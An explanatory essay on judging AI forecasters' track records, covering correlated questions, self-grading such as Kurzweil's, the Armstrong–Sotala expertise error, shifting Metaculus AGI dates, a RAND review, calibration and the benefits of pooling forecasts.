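*ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI systems as forecasters, treats its questions as independent. It acknowledges that this might exaggerate confidence in the differences between systems, but considers a serious error unlikely because the questions cover varied topics. A contest entirely about AI lacks that variety. One partial remedy, suggested in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023), is to give each group of related questions equal weight, however many questions it contains.

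### Easy questions and friendly graders

Contest organisers prefer questions whose answers they can look up, and this can distort a forecaster's record. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. AI questions tend to be about benchmark scores for the same reason.

Suppose a forecaster is right 90% of the time about benchmarks and 50% of the time about how companies and governments will respond. If all the scored questions concern benchmarks, the forecaster's record is 90%. But if a fifth of the questions a reader needs answered concern benchmarks and the rest concern those responses, the forecaster will be right on about 58% of them (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%).

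The mix of questions also affects which forecaster appears more skilled. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest in which half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the toss-ups gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another, with no insight into the rare events but a modest advantage on the toss-ups, wins with a score of about 0.10. Someone worried about a sudden jump in AI's abilities might still prefer the first forecaster's advice.

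Grading can introduce larger errors than question choice. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) split these into 172 statements for nine volunteers to grade. Each volunteer worked through the list in a random order, and a prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

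| Who arranged the grading | Share judged correct |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with nine volunteers | 42% true or weakly true |
| Kurzweil, first count | 102 of 108 (94%) |
| Kurzweil, second count | 127 of 147 (86%) |

Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive, because many of the predictions were specific and were made ten years ahead. They were more troubled by Kurzweil's own counts, which suggested that he was not learning from his mistakes. They concluded that his model of steady exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgment.

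Some forecasters grade their own work less generously. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, graded AI 2027 more strictly than at least one outside reader did. But readers can't know in advance how strict a forecaster will be.

### The record on human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, drawn from a larger collection covering 1950 to 2012. The predictions most often placed it 15 to 25 years away. Over a third fell in this range, according to their 2014 paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Someone who always says "in 20 years" predicts a date one year later every year, so the prediction contains little information about when human-level AI will arrive.

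The predictions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after excluding those for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, but this came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had mistaken a column describing how each person reached a prediction for one showing whether the person was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

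Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. Armstrong then compared the share of predictions in four groups that were for 10 to 25 years ahead: 54% for researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The common pattern still held for most groups, but the data no longer supported the claim that expertise makes no difference.

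A RAND review published in April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, nevertheless repeats the mistaken claim. Language models wrote most of the review's prose, and its human authors checked the references. That check would not necessarily catch this error, because the cited paper does make the claim.

The review is more useful on recent forecasts, which no longer follow the old pattern. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The expected wait fell from about 50 years to about seven, whereas it would have stayed constant if forecasters had kept saying "in 20 years". Metaculus uses an easier definition than many experts do, so its dates should be earlier than theirs, but this doesn't explain why the dates moved.

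The review gives specific dates a low rating, but it treats the move towards earlier dates as a strong signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. However, it warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If so, agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

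Nobody can yet score a forecast of artificial general intelligence, which is the largest gap the review identifies. Small teams also build the most influential forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Benchmarks may also lack independence. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

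The review advises governments to prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around one date, and to decide in advance what evidence should make them reconsider. One example of such evidence is AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks. For forecasters, it recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away.

### Whether accuracy carries forward

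People disagree about how much a good record on such milestones should count when judging longer-range forecasts. Some think that those who expected fast progress have earned more trust. Kokotajlo is probably their best example, because he predicted the right sequence of developments as well as a general speed by asking what people would do next with each technology. He told Asterisk that he had also extended trends in model size. Others can examine and reuse these methods, so his success is evidence for the methods as well as for his skill as a forecaster.

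This side also has a good answer to the problem of correlated questions. If several correct forecasts came from one correct view about how fast AI improves, they count as only one success. But that success is relevant, because forecasting when AI will automate research also depends largely on how fast AI improves.

The other side replies that a benchmark score depends mainly on the models, while research automation also depends on whether AI can choose good problems and recognise a promising result. Social effects also depend on managers, voters and governments. The machine learning experts in METR's 2025 trial understood the models well but greatly overestimated how much the models would help experienced programmers. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with their long-run views.

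That tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship, because only 38 questions had resolved and many had nothing to do with AI. People who expected fast progress can also point out that sceptics have no record on research automation either. If nobody's accuracy on other questions predicts accuracy on that subject, forecasters' records give no reason to prefer either the slow forecast or the fast one, which supports giving a wider range.

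The 1956 Dartmouth conference, which began AI as a field, is a good reason to be cautious about relying on a forecaster's record. Its organisers had an excellent record of solving problems with mathematics and early computers. They expected a selected group to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues thought this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available at the time, but the problems proved far harder.

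The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, correctly predicted in 1965 that optimism about AI would fade, and he gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of human language. But he also suggested that digital computers might be near their limits. Someone who trusted the Dartmouth organisers because of their record would have expected too much of AI, and switching to Dreyfus because of his correct prediction would have led them to expect too little.

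Research on experts helps explain such failures. According to a summary by Armstrong and colleagues, experts tend to do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback and poorly on unique tasks without it. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores is closer to the first kind of task, while forecasting the first full automation of AI research is closer to the second.

A forecaster's record can still be some evidence of skill on a related question. Suppose 30% of people who are skilled at forecasting benchmarks are also skilled at forecasting research automation, compared with 10% of everyone else. The success in the first calculation raised the chance that the forecaster was skilled at forecasting benchmarks from 10% to 36%. The same success raises the chance that they are skilled at forecasting research automation only from 12% to 17%.

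These figures are only an illustration because the true overlap is unknown, but some increase seems right. Someone who forecast coding benchmarks accurately deserves a fair amount of extra trust about whether agents will complete week-long programming experiments, and much less about unemployment. The record also has to include failures. Many people who were right about the general direction of AI overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores or early coding tools.

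### Making forecasts easier to trust

When forecasters give ranges, readers can check whether they were overconfident. The ranges in the AI Digest survey showed that its forecasters were overconfident about revenue but not about benchmarks, which medians alone could not have shown. This is not evidence that giving ranges makes forecasters more accurate.

Calibration should not be the only test of a forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine an election for pope with 100 candidates. Someone who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone else gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast appears less calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won instead of one in ten, but it is clearly more useful. It also has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

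Fixed resolution rules prevent a forecaster from deciding afterwards what "the code" meant. They work best when organisers also keep the same wording over several years, since a change of wording can move the median forecast by decades. Questions can still be resolved wrongly. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5% when an automated system resolved questions, and disputed decisions on Polymarket, a betting site with written rules. A forecaster who correctly gave an event a 99% chance would receive a Brier score of 0.98 if someone wrongly recorded that it had not happened.

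The case for intermediate milestones rests on evidence about feedback and evidence from the American intelligence forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. The RAND review cites research from that tournament suggesting that giving more weight to people with better records can substantially improve a combined forecast. It calls extending this method to long-range questions an open problem. Milestones are most useful when they are steps towards the event that matters. A forecaster interested in research automation would learn more from asking whether an agent can repeat a published study than from asking another question about contest puzzles.

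The Kurzweil case strongly supports having outsiders grade forecasts, because his own counts were about twice as favourable as the volunteers'. Several graders are better than one, and publishing each verdict lets others find mistakes, as Grace did with the table of predictions.

Pooling forecasts has the clearest measured benefit. Medians clearly beat individual forecasts in the 2022 tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that they also beat a rule assuming no change. But correlation limits the benefit of pooling, just as it limits what a list of successes can prove. If n forecasters have errors of typical size σ, with correlation r between any two, the typical error of their average is

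$$\sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}$$

Averaging 100 people's forecasts cuts the error by 90% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 29% if the correlation is 0.5. In the second case, adding a thousand more people would barely help. An organiser would gain more by adding a few forecasters who use different methods, or a simple trend line.
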